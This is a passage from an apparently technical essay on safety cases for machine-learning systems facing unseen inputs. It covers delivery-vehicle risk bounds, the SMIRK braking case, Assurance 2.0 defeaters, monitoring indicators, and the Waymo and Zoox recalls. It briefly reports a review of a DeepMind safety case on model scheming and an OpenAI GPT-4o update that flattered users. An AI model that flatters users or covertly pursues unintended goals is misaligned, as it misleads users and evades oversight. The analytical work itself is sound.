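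If the true miss rate were 20%, the monitor would have a 4.4% chance (0.8^14) of catching all 14 independent categories. Catching all 14 therefore supports a miss rate below 20% with 95% confidence. If the monitor misses one category, the same claim requires testing 22. Supporting a miss rate below 5% at the same confidence requires 59 categories with no misses. All images of the same withheld layout count as one category.

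A monitor with a true miss rate of 60%, as in two of the rows above, would pass this test about once in 370,000 attempts. If the withheld layouts differ only subtly from familiar ones, the operator should be prepared for the monitor to fail.

Engineers need to test the harm rate after a miss separately. They can suppress the alarm, set up unfamiliar layouts on a track and watch what the vehicle does. If it completes 59 independent trials without harm, the harm rate after a miss is below 5% with 95% confidence, because 0.95^59 is 4.8%. But these trials only imitate real misses, which probably involve layouts that the monitor classifies as familiar. The vehicle may then be more likely to drive on at normal speed.

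Both limits apply to novel patterns only if the withheld categories resemble them, and they may not. Engineers can withhold only what somebody has already recorded and named. Relatives of a withheld category may also remain in the training data. If engineers remove lanes closed by cones but keep lanes closed by barrels, the vehicle may cope better than it would with something really new. Engineers can also make the opposite mistake and withhold categories so bizarre that any monitor would catch them. The choice can be careless too. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* reports that one image in a traditional suite of supposedly "far" data was a re-encoded duplicate of an ImageNet validation image.

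The most convincing categories to withhold are probably those that entered the logs last, because they were new to the engineers when they first occurred. A reviewer should also ask whether anybody adjusted the threshold after seeing the results. If so, the operator needs a new set of withheld categories.

### A published case: SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Its ODD is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and SMIRK does not brake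 if the resemblance is too weak.

Not braking is an unusual fallback, but it follows from the hazard analysis. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but has no chance to counteract sudden braking for an object that is not a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues call "ghost braking".

The pedestrians and objects differed between datasets. The development data contained three adults and a cylinder. Spheres and cones appeared only in the internal tests. Cubes and pyramids appeared only in the final verification, along with a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.

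| Final verification | Limit | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% (165 images) | 3.2% (2,927 images) |

The monitor rejected all the basic shapes, and SMIRK would have failed its requirement on false detections without it. But it also made missed pedestrians about 18 times as common. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involved the construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data, whom the monitor had treated as an anomaly. SMIRK still met its 7% limit on missed pedestrians, so a reader who looked only at the requirements might not notice that almost all the additional misses involved one kind of person, whom a vehicle near road works will often meet.

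In the system tests, SMIRK never braked for a basic shape. It began braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including four with the construction worker, but still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios that began at close range.

Despite the large number of images, the evidence about unfamiliar objects is limited because only four shapes were absent from the development data. Four categories without a miss support a miss rate below about 53%, not below 1%. A cube is also much less like a pedestrian than a person pushing a wheelbarrow is. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that simulated data limit the validity of such negative examples. They also found the autoencoder unreliable at short range and switched it off for objects closer than 10 metres.

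### When the fallback causes harm

Kläs and colleagues list several fallbacks: a simpler algorithm with proven safety, a lower speed, a handover to a human driver, or a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a low-risk state. Each has its own hazards. The delivery vehicle has no driver to take over, and if it stops in a live lane, another vehicle may run into it or an ambulance may be unable to pass. For a chat assistant, the usual fallback is to refuse, which can harm someone who describes a medical emergency in unusual words. Refusals of legitimate requests may also mainly affect people whose language or dialect is rare in the test data.

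False alarms make these hazards matter more. Suppose the monitor accepts 95% of familiar road works and misses 20% of unseen kinds. If U is 0.3%, 20,000 encounters will produce about 1,000 false alarms and 48 correct ones. If one stop in 500 caused harm, the false alarms alone would use up the operator's allowance of one harm per 10,000 encounters. To show with 95% confidence that stopping causes harm less often than once in 500 stops, the operator would need about 1,500 stops without harm, in traffic like that on the real streets.

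The operator can change the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more unfamiliar layouts. A graded response is often better. The vehicle could slow down at a mild alarm and stop only at a strong one, preferably after leaving the lane. A chat assistant could ask a question before refusing, or give an emergency number along with the refusal. Engineers also have to test each response, because the safety case depends on b as much as on m.

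### Narrowing the ODD instead

The operator can also avoid some unfamiliar inputs by keeping the vehicle out of conditions where they occur. Suppose that night encounters make up 2% of the 20,000 logged encounters but contain 40 of the 60 categories seen only once. If the vehicle no longer operates at night, 20 of those categories remain among 19,600 encounters, and the estimate of U falls from 0.3% to about 0.1%. The operator should confirm this on new logs, because it chose to exclude night operation after looking at the counts.

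A clock enforces this rule much more reliably than a learned monitor detects strange layouts, and the safety case can give it numerical credit, as with the GPS check. However, the rule reduces the service, and it may increase risk elsewhere if human drivers take over the night deliveries. The vehicle also needs a safe response when it leaves the ODD unexpectedly, for instance if a delay keeps it on the street after dark.

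Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) works only for conditions that people can specify and a sensor can recognise in time. It is the better choice when unfamiliar patterns are concentrated in such a condition and the service doesn't need to operate in it. A novel layout on a permitted street at noon is still inside the ODD, so the operator needs either a monitor that can detect it or a vehicle that behaves safely even without an alarm.

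## Recording the residual risk in the assurance case

The operator of the delivery vehicle can now estimate how often unseen kinds of road works occur, how often the monitor misses them and how often a miss leads to harm. Somebody still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. That person probably did none of the testing, so the safety case needs to show where the gap is, how strong the evidence about it is and what could make the estimates wrong.

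### Where the gap enters the argument

A simple safety argument shows that the vehicle handles each known kind of road works and concludes that it handles road works in general. The conclusion follows only if the list of known kinds is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, observe that current safety cases often contain steps like this, where the smaller claims strongly suggest the larger one but do not guarantee it. They propose a stricter method, also called Assurance 2.0, in which the smaller claims must entail the larger one. Developers state any further condition as an explicit *side-claim*, which here is that the list includes every kind of road works. If they have no evidence for a side-claim yet, they can enter it as "something missing here" so that nobody forgets the weakness.

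For road works, the side-claim is almost certainly false. The logs contain 60 categories that appeared only once, so there are probably others that have not appeared at all. The operator can repair the argument by dividing encounters into the listed categories and "everything else", which together cover every encounter by definition. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses a similar remainder in an example about two hazards. The claim in doubt is then that the vehicle is safe enough in everything else. This is an improvement because the operator has evidence about how common unseen categories are and how the vehicle responds to them.

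A second gap lies between the test results and the vehicle's behavior on real streets. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates claims about "something measured" from claims about "something useful". The measured claim here is that the vehicle completed 100,000 simulated encounters without harm. The useful claim is that it rarely causes harm on real streets, which follows only if the simulation resembles those streets.

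Anyone who doubts that step can attach a *defeater*, a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. An unrepresented pattern is usually an *undercutting* defeater, because it means the tests fail to show that the vehicle is safe. It doesn't show that the vehicle is dangerous. If the vehicle hits a worker at a closure marked with projected light, the crash is a *rebutting* defeater, because it is evidence against the claim that the vehicle is safe.

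The same gap appears in a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on the company's own tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment.

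### What an unresolved defeater does

Assurance 2.0 combines a positive case with a deliberate search for defeaters and an assessment of the doubts that remain. In the positive case, developers have to ask whether their evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for this, at least informally, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

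where P(e | c) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and P(e | not c) its probability if the claim is false. The result is 0 for worthless evidence and 1 for evidence that could not exist if the claim were false.

Engineers might list the possible layouts before looking at any records. If the list is complete, no unlisted layout can turn up. If it omits one layout that occurs in 1 in 10,000 encounters, the chance of missing that layout is, as before, 74% over 3,000 encounters and 14% over 20,000. The measure is therefore about 0.15 for 3,000 encounters with no unlisted layout and 0.76 for 20,000. The smaller set is poor evidence that the list is complete, however well the vehicle performed in it.

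Developers can start the search for defeaters, but people building a case for their own product tend to find what supports it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding challengers from elsewhere in the company, and then outsiders, to look for flaws. A useful exercise is to imagine that the safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was.

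Suppose a challenger objects that the 14 kinds of road works used to test the monitor were all unusually easy to recognise. Until somebody investigates the objection, the claim about the monitor's miss rate is *unsupported*. So is every claim that depends on it, including the top claim that the vehicle meets its target, even if the evidence about known kinds is flawless. An unsupported claim can still be true, because a vehicle can be safe even when the argument for its safety is bad.

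The operator then has three options. It can refute the defeater, for instance by showing that independent engineers found the withheld kinds hard to tell from familiar ones. It can change the vehicle or the argument if the defeater is right. Or it can accept the defeater as a *residual doubt*, which means carrying it into the final decision without having removed or refuted it.

This last option needs the most scrutiny, because it restores support for the top claim without changing the vehicle or the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore allow it only if the risk of being wrong about the doubt, including the worst possible consequences, is below a set threshold. They call a doubt *significant* if it exceeds the threshold by itself, and developers cannot accept such a doubt as residual. A *minor* doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it. Minor doubts are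 *manageable* if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold. A doubt is *negligible* if even many similar ones do not matter.

The operator should record one doubt about the combined risk from all unseen kinds of layout, because many rare layouts can together use up the whole risk allowance. If "unusual cones" and "unusual lorries" had separate entries, each could be within the allowance even if their total risk exceeded it.

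Practitioners seem to find the search for defeaters useful. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, 12 of whom had used defeaters. One reported that the method revealed about 25 problems the organisation had missed in its earlier safety cases, roughly half of them hard to fix. But participants complained that there is no clear rule for when to stop looking.

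### Weak points in machine-learning arguments

Burton and Herd take a different approach in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023). They go through an argument for a neural network that recognises pedestrians and look for doubts about its stated context, its evidence and its inferences. Their analysis of a detector for unfamiliar inputs finds problems in all three:

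- The context is unclear because engineers cannot define an unfamiliar input precisely unless they can define the familiar ones, and they have no complete definition of a pedestrian.
- The evidence is weak because unfamiliar inputs are rare, so it is hard to measure how well the detector works.
- The inference is doubtful because nobody may know how much of the failure rate unfamiliar inputs cause. A perfect detector would achieve little if most failures occurred on familiar inputs.

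Burton and Herd also grade doubts by what it would take to reduce them. More data can reduce the uncertainty from a small sample, but it cannot establish that the data are relevant or that the analysts have understood how the environment works. For the delivery vehicle, more logs would narrow the range for U without establishing that the chosen categories separate the layouts that need different responses. A 95% limit therefore covers only the part of the uncertainty that is easiest to reduce.

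This makes their analysis a useful addition to Assurance 2.0, which shows which claims a doubt affects but not what kind of work might resolve it. When more testing will not help, they suggest restricting the environment or simplifying the task. For example, a network that has to avoid every obstacle does not need a complete definition of a pedestrian. Similarly, if the delivery vehicle treated any object it could not identify as a barrier, engineers would not need to list every piece of equipment a road crew might leave in the lane, but the vehicle would also stop more often for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

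### How to assess a risk nobody has imagined

Accepting a residual doubt requires a risk assessment, which normally needs the severity and likelihood of the harm, but both are unknown for a novel case. Barrett and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks. Nobody could test a model's ability to carry out kinds of attack that did not exist yet. The safety case accepted this limitation and relied on monitoring instead. The company would detect a novel attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and take the model offline within one more day.

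Barrett and colleagues then supposed some doubt remained about whether the monitoring would be fast enough. To accept that doubt, someone has to estimate how much damage an undetected novel attack could do and how likely it is, but monitoring was necessary because nobody had that information. They suspect the problem is common, since one can doubt whether any monitor for unknown dangers will notice them.

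They also propose a new category, *contextual doubt*, for external conditions that affect safety but are outside the developer's control. Bloomfield and Rushby's existing categories concern the logic of the argument, the evidence, and whether valid reasoning is sound in its context of use. A city that changes its rules for marking closures would create a contextual doubt about the delivery vehicle. The category is a helpful prompt to look outside the project, but it does not make the risk easier to assess.

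An assessor can estimate how often unseen road-work layouts will occur as a group without foreseeing any particular one. Assuming the worst outcome for each would avoid the need to estimate severity, but with U at 0.4% it would give a rate of harm 40 times the permitted one. The operator therefore needs evidence that the vehicle copes with most unseen layouts, and that evidence comes from layouts that somebody had already seen. For cyberattacks, the assessor cannot estimate even how often unseen inputs will occur, because U has no stable value when attackers choose the inputs.

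Barrett and colleagues briefly suggest putting more emphasis on *resilience* and arguing that it will be sufficient. This argument is most convincing when a safeguard limits the harm without having to recognise the situation. If a limiter keeps the delivery vehicle below 15 km/h on every street, whatever the layout, the vehicle has less than a quarter of the kinetic energy it would have at 30 km/h, and engineers can verify the limiter by conventional methods. An emergency stop triggered by the monitor is less resilient, because it fails whenever the monitor does.

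Resilience does not remove the doubt, however. A slow vehicle can still fall into a trench or block an ambulance, and the claim that moving slowly is safe everywhere depends on somebody having thought of every exception. That is easier to defend than the claim that a list of road works is complete, because a slow vehicle can cause serious harm in fewer ways. The cyber case has no equivalent of a speed limiter. Taking a model offline cannot undo an attack that has already succeeded, so the proposal is weakest for the cyber problem that prompted it.

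### A usable record

The statement "unknown scenarios remain" is true of every vehicle, so it gives the reader of a safety case no reason to accept or reject that case. No later discovery could show that the statement was wrong.

Google DeepMind's safety case did more than this, because the company listed specific defeaters and judged that its argument would still hold in the near future. But Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found no estimate of the risk from those defeaters and no explanation of why it was acceptable. They argue that for a safety-critical system, someone has to assess, communicate and accept the risk of each remaining doubt. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that developers of such systems have to document everything they did about a residual risk, and that a risk owner or duty holder decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

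A record with nine fields would meet these demands. The right-hand column shows what the delivery vehicle's operator might write.

| Field | What it should contain | Entry for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | What the evidence leaves out, and how analysts divided the categories | Kinds of road works absent from the 20,000 logs, divided by layout, lighting, weather and equipment |
| Affected claims | Every claim that would lose support | Safe enough in "everything else"; harmful failures in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters |
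| Evidence | Data, dates, software version and number of independent sources | 20,000 logs; 14 withheld kinds, all detected; 59 track trials without an alarm, none harmful; 100,000 simulated runs, none harmful |
| Bound and confidence | The highest rate the evidence allows, and how sure the operator can be | 7 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, with at least 80% confidence if the assumptions hold |
| Assumptions | Conditions that would invalidate the bound if false | Logged encounters are independent and typical; withheld kinds resemble novel ones; the simulator is accurate; stopping causes no harm |
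| Mitigations | Measures already in place, and what each depends on | Monitor; stop outside the traffic lane where possible; speed limiter |
| Owner | A named person who keeps the entry up to date | Head of vehicle safety |
| Accepting authority | A named person who can refuse the risk and did not build the case | Operations director, with date and signature |
| Trigger for review | Observable events that reopen the decision | Upper limit on U above 0.7%; any harmful failure; new software; a new district |

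The owner and the accepting authority should be different people, because someone who has spent a year on a safety case is badly placed to reject it. The triggers also have to be specific enough for a stranger to tell whether one has occurred; "significant changes in traffic" is too vague.

### Adding up the risk

The bound in the fourth row combines four upper limits, each with 95% confidence. The logs limit U to 0.004, the withheld kinds limit the monitor's miss rate to 0.2, and the track trials limit the harm rate after a miss to 0.05. Unseen kinds therefore contribute at most

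0.004 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 4 × 10⁻⁵

By the rule of three, 100,000 simulated runs on known kinds without a harmful failure limit the harm rate for those kinds to 3 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 7 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 14,000 encounters, which meets the target of 1 in 10,000.

The total meets the target only narrowly, and the operator cannot claim 95% confidence in it just because each limit has 95% confidence. Each of the four limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%, which leaves only 80% confidence that all four hold. The true confidence in the total may be higher, since one wrong limit need not push the total over the target.

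To have 95% confidence in the whole calculation, the operator can require 98.75% confidence in each of its four parts. The same evidence then gives limits of about 0.0043 for U, 0.27 for the miss rate, 0.072 for the harm rate after a miss and 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ for known kinds. The total rises to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, so the vehicle does not meet its target. A small amount of extra testing could fix this. If the monitor also catches six more withheld kinds and the vehicle completes 27 more track trials without harm, the total falls to about 9 × 10⁻⁵.

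More tests of the same kind will not fix the other weaknesses. The figure for known kinds depends entirely on the simulator. If the simulator reproduces only half of the failures that would occur on the street, the limit for known kinds doubles to 6 × 10⁻⁵ and the total reaches 1 in 10,000, which is no longer below the target. The 3,000 real encounters are too few to check whether the simulator is missing failures at that rate.

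The calculation also treats stopping as harmless. The monitor described earlier stops the vehicle in about 5% of encounters, mostly by mistake. At that rate, the remaining margin disappears if about 1 stop in 1,800 causes harm. To rule that out with 95% confidence, the operator would need to record about 5,300 stops in real traffic without any causing harm.

The total is most sensitive to how much of operation is unseen. Raising U from 0.4% to 1.4% raises the total to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. With the other limits unchanged, the total reaches the target when U is 0.7%, so the record uses that value as a trigger. A move to a new district could easily push U past it. If the 20,000 encounters came from only 800 sites, as in the earlier example, at least 7.5% of new sites might have an unseen kind of road works, and the total would be nearly eight times the target.

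### The dispute over quantified confidence

The calculation estimates the vehicle's failure rate. The assurance case could separately give a number for confidence in the argument itself, such as a 90% probability that the simulator is accurate enough.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tested 12 published methods for calculating such confidence and found that all of them could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby recount one example, in which cutting confidence in the completeness of a hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered the calculated confidence that the system was safe only from about 90.0% to 86.4%. An assessor could therefore be almost certain that the list was incomplete and still get nearly the same result. According to Diemert and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to justify putting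 a critical system into service.

Thirteen of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed also had a negative opinion of these methods. One had a positive opinion, two had none, and three gave unclear answers. Some thought a baseless number was worse than none, because managers might trust it. Others did not believe that experts could supply reliable inputs, or expected trouble defending "86% confidence" to a regulator. But only two of the 19 had used such a method on a real system, and neither was among the thirteen critics. The researchers also recruited participants from their own professional networks. The interviews are good evidence that the methods have a poor reputation, but much weaker evidence about how they perform.

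Bloomfield and Rushby defend a limited role for numbers. They had already argued in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measurement can capture confidence. They now calculate it only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound, so reviewers would reject a hazard list with 0.01% confidence before any calculation. Their method also multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim, which in Graydon and Holloway's example would give 89.9% with the good list and 0.009% with the bad one.

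An earlier version of Bloomfield and Rushby's method calculated overall confidence in an argument by multiplying the confidence in each of its parts. Barrett and colleagues found that a fragment with only seven parts needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplication for general use, because it takes little account of how the parts support one another. It is still correct when each step has to succeed in turn, as with detecting an attack, revising the safety case and shutting down the model. Confidence of 48%, 81% and 56% in those three steps gives only 22% overall.

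The newer method can also give misleading results if analysts choose the weights badly. It averages confidence over separate parts of a claim, weighted by how much of the concern or risk each part contains. Suppose the operator is 95% confident about known road works and has no confidence about unseen kinds. Overall confidence is 94.6% when the parts are weighted by share of encounters, which practically hides the problem, but 41% when they are weighted by share of the calculated risk, as intended.

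Numbers are more useful for finding out how much an argument has to bear. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the risk when the argument itself may be wrong:

risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

where P is confidence in the argument. For the delivery vehicle, the first risk is 7 × 10⁻⁵. If the argument is wrong, the operator might fall back on the 3,000 real encounters, which support a limit of only 1 in 1,000. With P at 90%, the overall risk is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, and P has to be about 97% for the vehicle to meet its target. Nobody can measure P, but the operator now knows that mild optimism about the simulator is not enough.

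Describing risk in words can cause misunderstandings. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, with serious consequences. They also give an example of the danger of relying on numbers. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on quantified risk estimates despite the engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather.

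A method can also look more reliable than it is because it gives consistent answers. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate the probability that various defeaters would prove justified. The estimates varied by only a few percentage points between runs, but similar models could all make the same mistake every time.

The critics are right that an unmeasured confidence score should not decide whether a vehicle goes into service. Their objection does not apply to the limits on U or on failure rates, which come from counts that anyone can check. An operator can reasonably use confidence scores to compare two arguments or find the weakest part of one, as long as it records which numbers came from tests and which from judgement.

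### Setting the acceptance criterion

This assumes that 1 in 10,000 is the right target. ISO 21448 calls for an acceptance criterion for each safety goal, from which developers derive criteria for parts of the system, such as perception. The criterion for a safety goal can be an accident rate that someone has to choose.

Civil aviation regulators, for example, set their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours by deciding how many disasters they would tolerate and dividing that number by the amount of flying. They required that no such failure be expected during the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type, which for a modern type means between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each.

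By the same reasoning, the delivery vehicle's target looks lenient. If the fleet meets 500 road works a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 18 harmful failures a year. A city that would tolerate one a year needs a limit of about 1 in 180,000, and the bound of 7 × 10⁻⁵ is more than ten times that limit. A target that seems strict for a one-vehicle trial may therefore be unacceptable for a fleet.

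Developers can also set a criterion by comparison, for example that the vehicle should harm people no more often than human drivers making the same deliveries. This is easier to explain to the public, but it requires data on how often human drivers cause harm at road works. The comparison may also hide a shift in who gets hurt, such as fewer injured passengers and more injured road workers.

A rate is incomplete without a definition of harm. The delivery vehicle's target counts a bruised ankle and a death equally, so the operator should probably set a separate, stricter limit for serious injuries. Google DeepMind's safety case did not define the "severe harm" it ruled out, and the company had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts as severe. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues replied that the developer has to choose a definition if society has not agreed on one. In their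 review, they defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

A threshold on an internal scale is harder to judge. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation approves a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the approved threshold of 0.25. An outsider cannot tell whether that threshold is strict or lax without knowing what the scores mean in injuries or losses. The comparison also leaves out the uncertainty in the 0.18, which could be larger than the gap between the two scores.

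The safety case should show who set the criterion and when. An operator who already knew that the bound was 7 × 10⁻⁵ might choose 1 in 10,000 simply because it is the nearest round number that the vehicle can meet.

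## Monitoring operation and revising the safety case

The triggers in the operator's record work only if someone keeps measuring the quantities they refer to. One trigger is met when the upper limit on U exceeds 0.7%, so after release the operator has to keep counting encounters with kinds of road works that were absent from the 20,000 logs.

### A trigger worked through

The safety case puts U at no more than 0.4%. If that is right, 5,000 new encounters should include at most about 20 from new categories, counting repeat encounters with the same new layout. A count of 40 would refute the estimate, because a count that high has a chance of only about 1 in 19,000 when the expected number is 20. It would also suggest a U of about 0.8%. With the other limits unchanged, that would raise the total risk to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, above the target.

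The operator should act well before the count reaches 40, because a count of 26 already puts the 95% upper limit on U above 0.7%. The chance of counting 26 or more is only about 0.6% if U is really 0.3%, as the Good–Turing estimate suggested, but 95% if U has risen to 0.7%. A fleet that meets 500 road works a day completes such a check every ten days. Over a year of checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20%, but a false alarm leads only to a review.

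As with the original logs, the operator should count sites instead of encounters if many of the unfamiliar encounters were at the same closure.

More seriously, the count could miss the worst encounters, because a vehicle that drives into a closure without recognising it may log an ordinary street. The operator needs an outside list to compare with the logs, such as the city's permits for road works.

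### Indicators tied to claims

UL 4600 calls measurements of this kind *safety performance indicators*. As Koopman and Wagner explain, each one relates directly to the safety case, and they include early warnings as well as counts of actual losses. The delivery vehicle's operator might use these:

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold for review |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen kinds make up at most 0.4% of encounters | Encounters in categories absent from the logs | 26 in 5,000 |
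| The monitor misses at most 20% of unseen kinds | New categories that raised no alarm | 5 of the first 10 |
| The monitor stops the vehicle in about 5% of encounters | Fallback activations | Fewer than 200 or more than 300 in 5,000 |
| Stopping causes no harm | Collisions and near misses involving a stopped vehicle | Any injury, or a rising rate of near misses |
| The simulator is accurate | Near misses on the street compared with those in simulation | Street rate more than twice the simulated rate |

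A fall in fallback activations deserves as much attention as a rise. It may mean that the streets have become easier to drive, or that the monitor is no longer detecting unfamiliar inputs it would once have caught.

Near misses are useful because they are much more common than harm. Suppose the vehicle has 50 near misses for every harmful failure. At the permitted rate, 5,000 encounters produce an average of about 25 near misses and 0.5 harmful failures. If the risk triples, there is still a 22% chance of no harmful failure, but near misses rise to about 75, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance. However, the ratio of 50 comes from familiar patterns, and a new pattern may have a different ratio. For example, a vehicle that can't detect an open trench may have very few near misses before it falls into one.

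Koopman and Wagner argue that developers have a duty to investigate every incident, including near misses, because the technology is uncertain, and that they should not wait for a clear trend in crashes before acting.

### Staged release

Monitoring limits harm more effectively if the fleet is small when a fault appears. Suppose an update makes the delivery vehicle fail harmfully in 1 in 500 encounters, and the operator takes a week to discover this and withdraw the update. If each vehicle has ten encounters a day, a fleet of 50 would have about seven harmful failures in that week, while a fleet of two would have about a one in four chance of having any.

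Gathering evidence with a small fleet is slow, since two vehicles need 250 days to collect 5,000 encounters. The operator could expand from two vehicles to ten and then to 50, and move on only if the indicators stay within their limits. Conditions at each stage also have to resemble those at the next, because a trial in quiet suburbs gives little reason to expand into the city centre.

Koopman and Wagner require a developer to expect adequate safety even at pilot scale, and they warn against setting low initial goals on the assumption that later updates will fix the bugs.

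Staging limits how many people are exposed to a fault, but a rare fault may still appear late. A layout that occurs in 1 in 10,000 encounters has a 61% chance of not appearing in a stage of 5,000 encounters, so the operator has to keep monitoring after the last expansion.

OpenAI's limited internal use of its model for long-running tasks, described earlier, was a stage of this kind, and it exposed failures that the evaluations had missed. OpenAI had a worse result with an earlier release, its 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI, offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update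 three days after releasing it.

Flattery was a known problem in language models, so this pattern was untested rather than novel. The trial was also a poor check because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A staged release can reveal a fault only if the fault worsens at least one of the release's indicators.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, both before and after a repair. Waymo described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). One vehicle on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes.

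On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation driving system, all capable of driving on freeways without a human driver. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the vehicle when it might be in one. Waymo installed it between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

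Waymo vehicles entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three vehicles entered lanes marked as closed with cones. They are probably the three that *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (KQED, 2026) describes entering a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame that week. In the same week, another Waymo vehicle appeared to try to get past a highway patrol traffic break.

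California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo halted freeway driving nationwide the following week and filed two recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers puts each recall at 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and is keeping the vehicles off freeways until it completes a final remedy.

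The second recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo vehicle was following an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Hand signals and blocked views are both ordinary, but an evaluation set can easily lack the combination. Waymo had completed an update for this problem by 6 November.

### What the recurrence shows

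Road works were a known category long before 2026, and lanes closed by cones were known after 18 May. The November entries are therefore known hazards (Area 2 of ISO 21448), unless the layouts differed in a way that matters. If analysts had put every cone closure in one category, they could not have foreseen these entries from an estimate of unseen mass.

It is unclear from the filings why the entries recurred. Waymo left the cause field blank in the June report. Its description of the defect could mean that the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. For November, Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, crediting it to the California regulator but linking to the NHTSA filing. The phrase describes what went wrong on the road, but not why the June repair failed to prevent it.

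Several explanations are possible. The repair may have worked for the layouts of April and May but not for variants of them, or it may have been incomplete even for those layouts. The June recall covered only fifth-generation systems, so the problem may have persisted in the sixth generation. A later update may also have weakened the repair.

It's also unclear how much the repair helped. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts are similar but hard to compare, because Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the first period and the June report mentions other events without counting them. A fair comparison would need the number of closures the fleet passed correctly, which the report doesn't include.

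The 13 earlier entries also occurred on only three dates. Vehicles with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the entries provide fewer than 13 independent observations. For the same reason, once one vehicle has entered a closure, the operator should route the others around it within minutes, before anyone knows the cause.

### A fire scene hidden by smoke

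An incident with a robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, seems more like the result of a gap in what the designers had prepared for. On 20 June 2026, the vehicle drove into an active fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and not marked with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed out with remote guidance from a Zoox employee. Zoox recalled all its vehicles. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire Scene* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the recall report as saying that the software "may fail to detect heavy smoke".

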